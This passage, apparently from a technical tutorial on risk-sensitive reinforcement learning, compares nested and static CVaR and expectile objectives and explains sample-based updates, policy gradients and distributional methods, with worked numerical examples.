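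Other coherent measures can favour randomising. Their example is a patient who decides each month whether to wait or have an organ transplant. Waiting carries a 0.1% risk of death per month, while the transplant carries a 9% risk but offers a longer life if it succeeds. These figures are illustrative. An agent that maximises expected months of life always waits. Under a nested measure that subtracts the average shortfall below the mean, the best deterministic policy is to have the transplant at once. If the agent may randomise, it chooses the transplant with a probability of 1.3% each month. They explain that the random delay spreads the danger of the transplant over a long wait. If the average over actions is taken outside the risk measure, randomising can't help, because a mean over actions never exceeds the value of the best one.

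### Hedging an option

Option hedging allows a direct comparison of the two objectives, because a bank that sells an option has to keep adjusting its hedge as prices move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021) begins with a stock whose price starts at 100 and changes twice. The seller of a call option must pay the amount by which the final price exceeds 100. The seller can hold shares to offset this payment, and wants to minimise the average of the worst 40% of losses.

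The best static plan is to buy 0.93 shares and then adjust the holding after the first move, which gives a worst-40% average loss of 26.36. If the stock falls to 80, for instance, the plan is to hold 0.50 shares, but a seller who reapplies the same measure at that point prefers 0.36. If the seller follows the new preferences, the worst-40% average loss measured from the start is 27.94. A seller who charged 26.36 for the option would have underestimated the necessary cover by 6%.

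Solving the nested version of the same problem at the same level gives a third hedge:

| Seller | Shares bought at the start | Value it computes | Actual worst-40% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, keeps to the plan | 0.93 | 26.36 | 26.36 |
| Static, plans afresh after the first move | 0.93 | 26.36 | 27.94 |
| Nested | 0.85 | 29.43 | 27.21 |

Even by the static measure, the nested seller does better than the seller who re-plans, because the nested seller buys the first shares knowing what trades will follow. The nested seller still does worse than a seller who can commit, and asks for more money than either of the others, because its figure of 29.43 overstates the actual tail average by about 8%.

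Marzban and colleagues then trained neural networks to hedge a one-year option on Apple stock with monthly adjustments, using simulated prices and expectiles at level 0.1. On new price paths, the seller's static risk was 0.55 with the static policy and 0.56 with the nested one. When they applied the same policies to options with less time left, the static policy's risk was 0.52 at six months and 0.31 at one month, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for the nested policy. They had trained the static policy to control only the risk of the full year, measured from its start. Training it separately for each maturity would probably remove much of this disadvantage. For an option on a basket of five stocks, the two policies' static risks were closer.

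Nested risk measures can also be used to price options. The equal risk price leaves the buyer and the seller with the same risk after both have hedged. It is half the difference between the seller's risk and the buyer's risk at a price of zero. For the one-year option, the nested risks are 0.75 for the seller and −0.23 for the buyer, so the price is 0.49. The same value functions give prices for all shorter maturities.

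### The choice between nested and static objectives

The strongest reason to use a nested objective is that some agents can't commit to a plan. A later version of the agent, or a new manager, will apply the same risk measure to the situation it finds. The earlier traveller lost five minutes for certain by re-planning on the way. A nested traveller foresees the detour from B′ and drives straight through B. Çavuş and Ruszczyński recall that the nested form follows from monotonicity and time consistency, so an agent that insists on both has few alternatives. But a traveller who could commit to the plan through B′ would get a better worst-fifth average than the nested traveller does.

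The other reason to apply the risk measure at every step is computational. An agent with a nested objective doesn't need to track a running total of its rewards, and it receives each reward when it occurs. Marzban and colleagues tested the effect of this by withholding all rewards until the end and storing accumulated wealth in the state. The same algorithm then learned more slowly, and the seller's risk settled at 1.01 instead of 0.91. Part of this advantage depends on how the static problem is set up, since the reward redistribution of Muni and colleagues also gives an agent with a static objective a signal at every step.

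Defourny and colleagues argue that relying on Bellman's principle determines how an agent can take risk into account. This is a reason for caution about the computational argument, because a quantity can be easy to compute recursively without being one that anyone wants. Few people who ask for protection against the worst tenth of outcomes have in mind an event with a probability of one in ten billion.

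The nested value makes sense as a guarantee against model error when the agent distrusts its transition probabilities and the errors could differ at every step. This interpretation is less convincing when the probabilities are well known, as in a casino, because the adversary then represents no real model error. A milder risk level reduces the excess caution, and this works for a fixed horizon and step length. But a level tuned to twenty plays will be too lenient for two, and in most decision problems the amount of risk also varies from state to state, so one level can't match the static objective everywhere.

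A safety requirement about a share of complete runs, such as the worst 5% of operations, calls for the static objective and a running total. The nested objective suits an agent that will be judged again at every stage, or one whose model may be wrong in a different way at each step. For such an agent, the expectile has two advantages over CVaR. It gives some weight to every possible next state, and it lets the agent learn each step's value by regression on observed transitions.

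## Learning step-by-step risk values from samples

An agent that learns by acting usually sees only one next state each time it takes an action. This is enough to learn the mean, because each outcome is an unbiased estimate of it and the agent can average many of them. But the expectile or CVaR of a single outcome is just that outcome, so an agent that applied the risk measure to each sample and averaged the results would still learn the mean.

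An agent can estimate the risk at each state it visits by simulating many next states and computing the risk of that sample. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that these extra simulations take a lot of computation and are impossible where the agent cannot obtain new observations, as in trading or medical trials. If the risk measure is elicitable, meaning that it minimises an expected loss, the simulations are unnecessary because the agent can take a small step down the gradient of that loss after every transition.

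### The expectile update

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the nested value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy $\pi$, and let $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. After a move to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent compares its estimate with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The difference is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a).$$

Ordinary learning moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of $\delta$. The gradient of the expectile's loss weights the error by its sign:

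$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\, w\, \delta, \qquad w = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \delta > 0,\\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } \delta < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Yun Shen and colleagues proposed updates of this kind in 2014 for small problems with a table of values, and Marzban and colleagues used one to train a neural network.

The earlier lottery, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, has an expectile of −40 at level 0.1. With a step size of 1, the update changes the estimate as follows:

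| Current estimate | Change after a prize | Change after a loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | +7 | −27 | +3.6 |
| −40 | +5 | −45 | 0 |
| −20 | +3 | −63 | −3.6 |

When the estimate is −40, the upward updates from nine prizes exactly offset the downward update from one loss. If a second play follows the first, the target for the first play is its reward plus the second play's learned value of −40, which gives −30 after a prize and −130 after a loss. The updates for the first play then balance at −80, the nested value of two plays.

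With a constant step size, the estimate never settles. At $\eta = 0.1$, an estimate that starts at 0 takes about 200 plays to come within 1 of −40 on average, and even then each loss lowers it by about 4.5. The step sizes must therefore shrink, but not too fast. Luo and Delage prove that the estimates converge with probability one to the policy's nested expectile if, for each state and action, the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Ordinary Q-learning has the same step-size conditions. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit satisfies both, provided the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards.

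The proof also suggests that learning is slower when the objective is more risk-averse. For $\alpha \le 1/2$, an average update of the whole table removes at least a fraction $\eta\,\alpha(1-\gamma)$ of the largest error. With the same step size, the guaranteed progress at $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore one-fifth of that for the mean ($\alpha = 1/2$).

### Longer targets change the objective

Many learning algorithms add up the rewards of several steps before they use an estimated value, because information about late rewards then travels back faster. When the objective is the mean, the number of steps $n$ does not affect the value that the agent eventually learns. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, prove that the $n$-step expectile operator is a contraction with factor $\gamma^n$ at every level between 0 and 1, but that its solution depends on $n$. At levels of 1/2 and above,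 multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the value. Reversing the signs of the rewards shows that, at cautious levels (those below 1/2), the same change in $n$ never lowers the value.

For two plays of the lottery at level 0.1, one-step targets give −80 and two-step targets give −51.4, which is the static expectile of the total. Lengthening the targets to learn faster therefore also moves the agent's objective towards the static one.

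### Two ways to learn CVaR

CVaR has no loss of its own, so the agent has to learn a quantile $q(s,a)$ as well. Coache and colleagues learn both numbers by minimising a joint loss. In terms of rewards, for targets $y = r + \gamma V(s')$ between $-C$ and $C$, and without a term that does not involve the estimates, their loss is

$$S(q, c, y) = \ln(C - c) + \frac{1}{C - c}\Bigl( c - q + \frac{1}{\alpha}(q - y)_+ \Bigr),$$

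where $c$ is the estimate of CVaR. Like the exponential loss of Fissler and Ziegel, it has its smallest expected value at the true VaR and CVaR.

One neural network estimates the quantile, and another estimates the gap between the quantile and CVaR. The second network's output is never negative, so the quantile and CVaR estimates stay in the correct order. A slowly updated copy of the networks, called a target network, estimates the value of the next state, which keeps the training target from shifting with every update.

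Coache and colleagues prove that large enough networks can approximate the nested CVaR of a fixed policy to any accuracy. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such networks. Their method also requires the quantile to be unique. In the lottery, it is unique at level 0.2 but not at level 0.1, where any number between −90 and 10 is a quantile. Errors at later steps carry over to earlier ones, so they advise training the critic for longer when the horizon is long.

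Luo and Delage avoid the joint loss because it is not convex and its gradients contain extra factors that may make learning unstable. In the formula above, the gradient with respect to $c$ contains the factor $1/(C-c)^2$. With $C = 100$, the same error moves the CVaR estimate almost eight times as far when the estimate is 50 as when it is −40. They use two simpler updates instead:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta_q\,\bigl(\alpha - \mathbf{1}_{y<q}\bigr), \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \eta_Q\,\Bigl( q - \frac{1}{\alpha}(q-y)_+ - Q \Bigr).$$

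The first is ordinary quantile regression. The second averages the expression inside the optimisation formula for CVaR, using the current quantile in place of the maximiser.

For the lottery at level 0.2, any $q$ between −90 and 10 rises by $0.2\eta_q$ after a prize and falls by $0.8\eta_q$ after a loss, so it rises by $0.1\eta_q$ on average. Above 10, $q$ falls by $0.8\eta_q$ every time, so it settles at 10. The second update then averages 10 after a prize and 10 − 100/0.2 = −490 after a loss, weighted by their probabilities. This gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 490 = −40, the correct CVaR.

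The occasional −490 makes the CVaR estimate noisy. The expectile at 0.1 is also −40, but with large samples, estimating this CVaR as accurately takes about 3.2 times as many plays, even if the agent already knows the quantile. If the sample happens to contain too many losses, their weight in the CVaR estimate grows in proportion to their number, while their weight in the expectile estimate grows more slowly.

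The quantile estimate has to converge faster than the CVaR estimate, because a wrong quantile makes the CVaR estimate too low. If $q$ stayed at −40, for example, $Q$ would settle at −65. The convergence theorem therefore also requires $\eta_Q/\eta_q$ to tend to 0. Step sizes of $1/n$ for CVaR and $1/n^{0.6}$ for the quantile satisfy all the step-size conditions. The theorem also assumes that the estimates stay bounded, that quantiles are unique and that the rewards have bounded densities. It does not cover the lottery, which has only two outcomes and therefore no density, even though the updates balance at the right values. The convergence proof for the expectile does not use densities.

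### Improving the policy

These updates evaluate a fixed policy. In an actor–critic algorithm they form the critic, and a second component, the actor, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise its value. If the agent averages over its own random actions outside the risk measure, the gradient of the nested value is

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}^*\Bigl[\, \sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Bigr].$$

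The star means that the runs follow the worst-case transitions in the risk envelope, while the agent's experience follows the real ones. To use the formula, the agent has to find the worst reweighting at each step, usually by solving a constrained optimisation problem. Marzban and colleagues mention earlier algorithms that needed up to five neural networks for this.

In version B of the two-state example, the agent reaches $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally often. Under the nested expectile at 0.2, the adversary gives $s_2$, with its payment of −100, a weight of 0.8. The true gradient therefore weights the contribution from $s_1$ by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Under nested CVaR at 0.5, that weight is 0 because $s_2$ makes up the entire worst half of outcomes, so the agent learns nothing about how to act in $s_1$.

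Luo and Delage replace the true gradient with a surrogate that ignores the envelope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

The update treats $Q$ as fixed, and $d$ can be any distribution that gives every state a positive probability. The risk measure enters only through $Q$. They analyse the softmax policy, which has one parameter for each state and action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. For this policy the update is

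$$\theta(s,a) \leftarrow \theta(s,a) + \eta\, d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - V(s)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the agent in $s_1$ begins by choosing each action half the time. With the expectile at 0.2, the gamble has a value of −9.1 and the safe action 0, so $V(s_1)$ is about −4.5. The update raises the parameter of the safe action and lowers that of the gamble by the same amount. The choice of $d$ affects only how quickly this happens.

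The surrogate is not the gradient of the policy's value, so it needs its own proof that each step helps. For rewards between 0 and 1, Luo and Delage require

$$\eta \le \frac{1-\gamma}{5},$$

which is 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A step this small cannot lower $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$ in any state if $Q$ keeps its old values. The new policy therefore does at least as well as the old one in every next state, judged by the old values. Since the risk measure is monotone, applying the new policy's nested Bellman operator to the old $Q$ cannot lower it anywhere. Applying the operator again cannot lower it either, and repeated application converges to the new policy's own $Q$. The new values are thus at least as high as the old ones for every state and action.

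The values keep rising but are bounded, so they converge, and Luo and Delage prove that the limit is optimal. The improvement argument uses monotonicity, so it is not limited to CVaR and the expectile. But it requires exact values of $Q$ and a separate parameter for each state and action. In a neural network, a parameter change that helps in one state can hurt in another, so the guarantee no longer applies.

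### The full actor–critic loop

In practice the algorithm updates the critic and the actor together instead of waiting for exact values:

1. The agent takes an action from its current policy and stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes the target $r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \bar\pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar Q(s',a')$ for each transition, where $\bar\pi$ and $\bar Q$ are slowly moving copies of the policy and the critic.
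3. It applies the expectile update to $Q$, or the two CVaR updates to $q$ and $Q$.
4. It moves the policy along the gradient of $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$ for the states in the batch.
5. It moves the two copies a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from transitions that older policies produced. An old transition is still a valid sample of what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy update sums over all actions, so it does not matter which action the agent took. With continuous actions, the agent approximates the sums by sampling actions, and Luo and Delage used ten per update.

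The CVaR version needs three different learning speeds. In the paper's small grid problems, the step sizes were 0.01 for the quantile, 0.001 for CVaR and 0.0005 for the policy. The paper lists the difficulty of tuning them as a limitation.

### Other ways to update the policy

Coache and colleagues keep the true gradient and take the envelope from the critic. For CVaR, the worst density is $1/\alpha$ below the quantile and 0 above it, so the learned quantile determines it. When the target after an action falls below the quantile, the action becomes less likely in proportion to the shortfall. Only samples in the tail contribute to this signal, so the method simulates $1/\alpha$ times as many runs for each policy update. Errors in the learned quantile also distort the gradient.

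Marzban and colleagues use a deterministic policy, a network that outputs the number of shares to hold. The critic estimates how the value changes with the action, and the actor shifts the action in the direction that improves it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a = \pi_\theta(s)} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

This update omits the policy's effect on $Q$. The usual justification for this covers only the mean, and Marzban and colleagues left extending it to risk measures for future research, pointing to the near-optimal hedges they obtained. Luo and Delage show that their surrogate reduces to this update when a Gaussian policy's variance shrinks to zero. That makes the omission more plausible, but their convergence theorem covers only softmax policies. The deterministic method also needs continuous actions, because it differentiates $Q$ with respect to the action.

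Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, use the expectile to give game-playing agents different attitudes to risk, from cautious levels below 1/2 to risk-seeking ones above. They modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns only from runs of the current policy. The critic stores one value per state, and the actor favours actions with a high expected weighted error

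$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, w\,\delta \,\bigr], \qquad \delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The balance equation makes $A(s,a)$ zero when $V(s)$ equals the expectile of action $a$ and negative when $V(s)$ is higher. At level 0.2 with $V(s_1) = 0$, the error in $s_1$ is 0 for the safe action and 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 50 = −4 for the gamble. Luo and Delage use this property to show that the method optimises the nested expectile, a result that Jiang and colleagues had not stated.

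While the policy is still random, however, the critic of Jiang and colleagues learns a different value, because it averages the weighted errors over the agent's actions as well as the outcomes. It therefore counts the randomness of the policy as risk. If the agent chooses each of the two actions in $s_1$ with equal probability, this critic converges to −6.25, while the average of the two expectiles is about −4.5. The difference disappears as the policy becomes deterministic.

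### Expectiles for robustness

Clavier and colleagues use the same critic to reduce overestimation. A learning agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated, and those errors then spread through the targets. The actor–critic algorithm TD3 counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Clavier and colleagues instead train one critic with the expectile loss at a level below 1/2 and leave the actor's update unchanged. Because the nested expectile is a worst-case mean, the change also protects the agent against differences between training and use.

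Their operator applies the expectile only to the next state's value, whereas their loss applies it to the reward as well. The two agree if the state and action determine the reward, but if the reward is random, the trained critic also penalises that randomness.

The level is a tuning parameter here and need not express anyone's attitude to risk. In one variant, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs) picks the level from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, favouring levels after which the total reward rose. Another variant trains the agent in many randomly altered environments to expose it to conditions that the original never produces. The two variants do not combine well because the bandit cannot distinguish low rewards caused by a poor level from those caused by a difficult environment.

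### Why implicit Q-learning is not risk-averse

Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, also trains on an expectile loss, but its objective is the ordinary expected return. It learns from a fixed dataset and must avoid relying on values for actions missing from the data. It therefore sets $V(s)$ to a high expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions in the data, which approximates the value of the best of those actions. It learns $Q$ from the targets $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the randomness of the environment.

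Suppose the data for $s_1$ contain the gamble and the safe action equally often. Their mean payoffs are 40 and 0, and the 0.9-expectile of these two means is 36. As the level approaches 1, the expectile approaches 40, the mean of the better action. The 0.9-expectile of the observed payoffs themselves is about 76, far above either mean, because it gives extra weight to lucky outcomes of the gamble.

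Panahi and colleagues apply a high expectile to observed returns to offset the low rewards of older policies in stored data. They prove that their method finds the policy with the best expected return when the environment is deterministic, and they warn against using it in highly random environments. Clavier and colleagues state that the expectile operator stops being a contraction above 1/2, but the theorem of Panahi and colleagues contradicts this. Learning can still converge at a level above 1/2, but such a level makes the agent risk-seeking if the loss is applied to random outcomes, and selects good actions if the loss is applied only to their means.

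## Learning policies for the risk of the total return from samples

An agent with a nested objective can learn from single transitions. A static objective measures the risk of the total return over a complete run, so an agent with this objective has to learn from complete runs unless it adds the running total to its state and uses Q-learning. The most popular alternative to Q-learning is the policy gradient method, in which the agent runs its current policy many times and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the CVaR or the expectile of the returns.

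### The CVaR policy gradient

For each run, let

$$G = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction of $G$ makes the actions of that run more likely. The gradient of the mean return is $\mathbb{E}[(Z-b)\,G]$, where the baseline $b$ can be any constant because $G$ averages to zero.

The gradient of CVaR follows from its optimisation formula, the maximum over $y$ of $y - \mathbb{E}[(y-Z)_+]/\alpha$. A small change in $\theta$ changes both the distribution of $Z$ and the best $y$. The change in $y$ has no first-order effect, because the expression is flat at its maximum. We can therefore hold $y$ at $v = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]$ and differentiate only the expectation:

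$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z - v)\,\mathbf{1}_{Z\le v}\;G\bigr].$$

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives this formula by differentiating the average over the tail directly. To estimate the gradient, the agent sorts the returns of $N$ runs and uses the return at position $\alpha N$, rounded up, as $v$. It then averages $(Z-v)\,G$ over the runs with returns at or below $v$. The estimate has a bias of order $1/\sqrt N$ because $v$ is itself an estimate. The paper proves that gradient ascent with this estimator converges to a local optimum, assuming bounded returns with a continuous distribution.

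Unlike the gradient of the mean, the CVaR gradient needs a particular baseline, $v$. In version A of the two-state example, an agent that gambles in $s_1$ with probability $q$ has a CVaR of $-14q$ at level 0.5, and the formula gives the correct slope of −14. Applying the ordinary gradient to the worst half of runs, without $v$, gives −20. If every reward were 100 lower, the true slope would still be −14, but the version without $v$ would give +40 and push the agent towards the gamble. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from omitting $v$ can be arbitrarily large.

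### Why good runs go unnoticed

The estimator discards every run whose return is above $v$. At level 0.05, a batch of 400 runs leaves only 20 to learn from, so the estimate is noisy.

The discarded runs are also the successful ones, a problem that Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call blindness to success in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, for up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and, when present, takes away 32 points on average. A longer route avoids the guard and has a better CVaR at level 0.05.

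During training, up to 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard, and all of them returned −32. When the worst 5% of runs all have the same return, $Z - v$ is zero for each of them, so the gradient vanishes. The agent took the long route in up to half of the runs in a batch, but those runs were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that route.

A larger batch does not help. Suppose that a share $\beta > \alpha$ of runs have the same lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of getting any signal from better runs within $n$ updates of $N$ runs each is at most

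$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 400$, this is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Small changes to the policy leave the CVaR unchanged, so the problem is not in the estimator. Tamar and colleagues' assumption of continuous returns rules out such plateaus.

### Changing the risk level and the training conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. One is to start training at level 1, where the objective is the mean, and gradually lower the level to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. Early on, the agent therefore learns from all runs, including the good ones.

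The other remedy is to sample dangerous conditions more often. In the maze, the sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges, and it learns which settings produce the worst returns. The algorithm corrects for the changed frequencies by weighting each run by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. If the sampler could draw runs exactly from the tail, it would cut the variance of the gradient to at most $\alpha$ times its original value, which would make up for the discarded data.

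In the maze, neither the changing risk level nor the sampler was enough on its own. With only the changing risk level, the agent learned the short route, which has the best mean return, and did not switch later. With only the sampler, it still overlooked the long route. With both, it experienced successful runs under bad conditions and learned the long route. The sampler requires some control over the training environment, which is possible in a simulator but not with a fixed record of past experience.

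### Capping the returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but replace its return $Z$ by $\min(Z, C)$ for some cap $C$. The agent then maximises the mean of the capped returns with a standard algorithm. If $C$ is the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy, the result is also CVaR-optimal. The reason is that every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(Z,C)] \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z],$$

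with equality when $C$ is the VaR of that policy. The optimal policy attains equality, so any policy with an equal or higher capped mean must have at least the same CVaR.

The cap $C$ is the target $y$ from the running-total method, since $\min(Z,C)$ equals $C$ minus the shortfall below $C$. Mead and colleagues also add the running total to the state and spread the capped return over the steps, so the reward for step $t$ is $\min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C)$, where $R_t$ is the total after step $t$. Without discounting, this is the same redistribution that Muni and colleagues later used for value iteration.

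The right cap is unknown, so the agent moves $C$ a fraction of the way towards its current VaR after each update. It also keeps $C$ above a fixed minimum, because all runs would score the same if the cap fell too low. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the VaR of the optimal policy.

Even with a safe minimum, the cap can settle at the wrong value. In version A at level 0.8, an agent whose cap starts below 33.3 settles on the safe action instead of the better gamble, just as a local search over targets would.

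The minimum cap can also be too high in practice. In Mead and colleagues' versions of the guarded maze, setting it to the optimal policy's VaR led the agent to the short route. They explain that with a low cap, a run can take a long route and still reach the cap, so the route's length makes no difference at first and the agent has time to discover the safe route.

### Predicting whether a run will end in the tail

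A run that ends well may have included a dangerous decision, and a run that ends badly may have included good ones. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, therefore weight each reward separately. The weight $Q_t$ is the probability, judged just after step $t$, that the final return will be at or below a threshold $y$. By the tower property,

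$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t Q_t\, r_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{Z \le y}\, Z\bigr].$$

If $y$ is the VaR and the return has no probability mass there, the right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the CVaR.

Two plays of the earlier lottery, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, show how the weights work. With a threshold of 0, the tail consists of every run with at least one loss and has probability 0.19. A prize on the first play gets a weight of 0.1, the chance that the run then ends in the tail, and a loss on the first play gets a weight of 1. The weighted rewards average −16.2 per run, and dividing by 0.19 gives −85.3, the CVaR at that level. The ordinary estimator would discard 81% of these runs, but here every run contributes at least its first reward.

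For a Markov policy, $Q_t$ depends only on the next state and the distance between the running total and the threshold. The agent can therefore learn $Q_t$ by ordinary prediction, from whether each run ended below the threshold. Changing the policy also changes the threshold and the probabilities, so the policy update includes correction terms for both. If the multiplier of the threshold term equals the threshold, this term is the VaR baseline in the CVaR gradient.

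Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, turned the idea into a value-based method. For each state $s$, remaining target $y$ and action $a$, the agent learns the probability $g$ that the remaining return will be at most $y$. It also learns $f$, the mean of the remaining return when runs above $y$ count as zero. These satisfy

$$g(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(s', y-r, a')\bigr], \qquad f(s,y,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s',y-r,a') + g(s',y-r,a')\,r\bigr].$$

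The agent chooses the action with the highest $f - y\,g$, which is the negative of the mean shortfall below $y$. The method therefore solves the same problem as Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, but each reward enters the update when it occurs. To avoid blindness to success, the agent draws its starting target at random around its best estimate. With a very high target it behaves like a risk-neutral agent, so some of its runs are less risk-averse than others. Muni and colleagues object that the method must learn two functions instead of one and works only for finite horizons.

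*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of VaR over all levels below $\alpha$. Because VaR has an exact recursion, every transition can improve the agent's estimates of the quantiles. The algorithm adds a gradient for these quantiles to the usual CVaR gradient, which speeds up learning without changing the objective. It is unknown whether the quantile part converges by itself from any starting point, but the algorithm can reduce that part's weight to zero as training proceeds.

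### The expectile policy gradient

The expectile has no tail to select, so its gradient uses every run from the start. Patel and colleagues derive it from the balance equation. Let $\ell(x)$ be $\alpha x$ for positive $x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$ for negative $x$. The expectile $e$ of the return under the current policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\ell(Z - e)\bigr] = 0 .$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so its derivative is also zero. A change in $\theta$ alters the probabilities of the runs, which contributes $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z-e)\,G]$. It also moves $e$, which contributes $-\nabla e$ times the average slope of $\ell$. Solving for $\nabla e$ gives

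$$\nabla_\theta\, e_\alpha[Z] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Z-e)\,G\bigr]}{\alpha\,\mathbb{P}(Z > e) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}(Z \le e)} .$$

The derivation requires that the return equal $e$ with probability zero, because $\ell$ has a kink there. To estimate the gradient, the agent uses bisection to solve the balance equation on a batch of runs and substitutes the solution for $e$.

In version B at level 0.2, an agent that gambles in $s_1$ with probability $q$ has an expectile of $8q - 80$. The formula's numerator is 4 and its denominator is 0.5, which gives the correct slope of 8. Following the gradient therefore increases $q$ towards 1, and always gambling in $s_1$ is the best plan for the static expectile.

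The expectile gradient does not vanish when the worst returns are all equal. Suppose that 90% of runs in a maze return −32 and the other 10% return 0. The CVaR gradient is zero at every level below 0.9. The expectile at 0.1 is −31.6, so in the numerator of its gradient, each successful run has a factor of 3.2 and each failed run has a factor of −0.35. The agent can therefore learn from its successes immediately. This is an advantage only if the expectile is an acceptable objective, since the signal comes from gains that CVaR ignores.

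### How accurate the expectile estimates are

Patel and colleagues bound the error of each part of the algorithm. For a fixed policy and $m$ independent runs, the estimated expectile $\hat e$ satisfies, at cautious levels,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat e - e)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \Bigl(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Bigr)^2\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Z-e)^2]}{m} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is 81, and the corresponding bound on the average absolute error has a factor of 9. For a single play of the lottery at this level, $\mathbb{E}[(Z-e)^2]$ is 2,500, so by the bound the root-mean-square error with 10,000 plays is at most 4.5. The usual large-sample formula gives about 0.8. The bound is loose here because it must hold even for the least favourable distribution.

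No other estimator can improve on the rate at which the error falls. Patel and colleagues show that, for any method that observes $n$ transitions, some decision process in the class they consider produces an average absolute error of at least

$$\frac{3}{32\sqrt n} .$$

With a fixed horizon $T$, $n$ transitions make up about $n/T$ runs, so the upper bound also falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The two bounds do not determine how the error must depend on the horizon or the risk level.

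The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at most a constant divided by $m$. This bound needs stronger assumptions, including that returns are bounded and have a bounded density. The constant can grow as fast as $1/\alpha^6$ as the level $\alpha$ falls, so the guarantee is weak for very cautious agents.

Patel and colleagues prove only that the complete algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point may not even be a local optimum. Reducing the expected squared gradient to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ runs, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about eight times as many. This guarantee is weaker than the one for nested expectiles, where the softmax policy converges to the best policy if its values are exact.

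### Learning the whole distribution of the return

A distributional agent can compute any risk measure from the return distributions it learns. It usually represents each distribution by $N$ equally likely points. The $i$th point estimates the quantile at level $(2i-1)/(2N)$, and the agent learns it with the quantile loss. A small set of points can miss a rare bad outcome. For example, with four points, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and all four quantiles of the lottery are 10.

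An agent can store expectiles instead. At level 0.125 the lottery's expectile is −33.8, so even a small set of expectiles reflects the possible loss of 90. But an expectile is not a possible outcome, so the agent must convert the set into a distribution before each update, as Rowland and colleagues found. Jullien and colleagues also studied distributional learning with expectiles in 2023.

When an agent estimates CVaR from a limited number of quantiles, the error bound of Marthe and colleagues is

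$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{H\,\Delta}{2N},$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $\Delta$ is the length of the interval that contains the returns. On their chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, the bound with 1,000 quantiles is 24.5 at level 0.1 and 9.8 at level 0.25. The true CVaR at level 0.1 is about 28, so the bound guarantees very little there. The measured errors were several times smaller.

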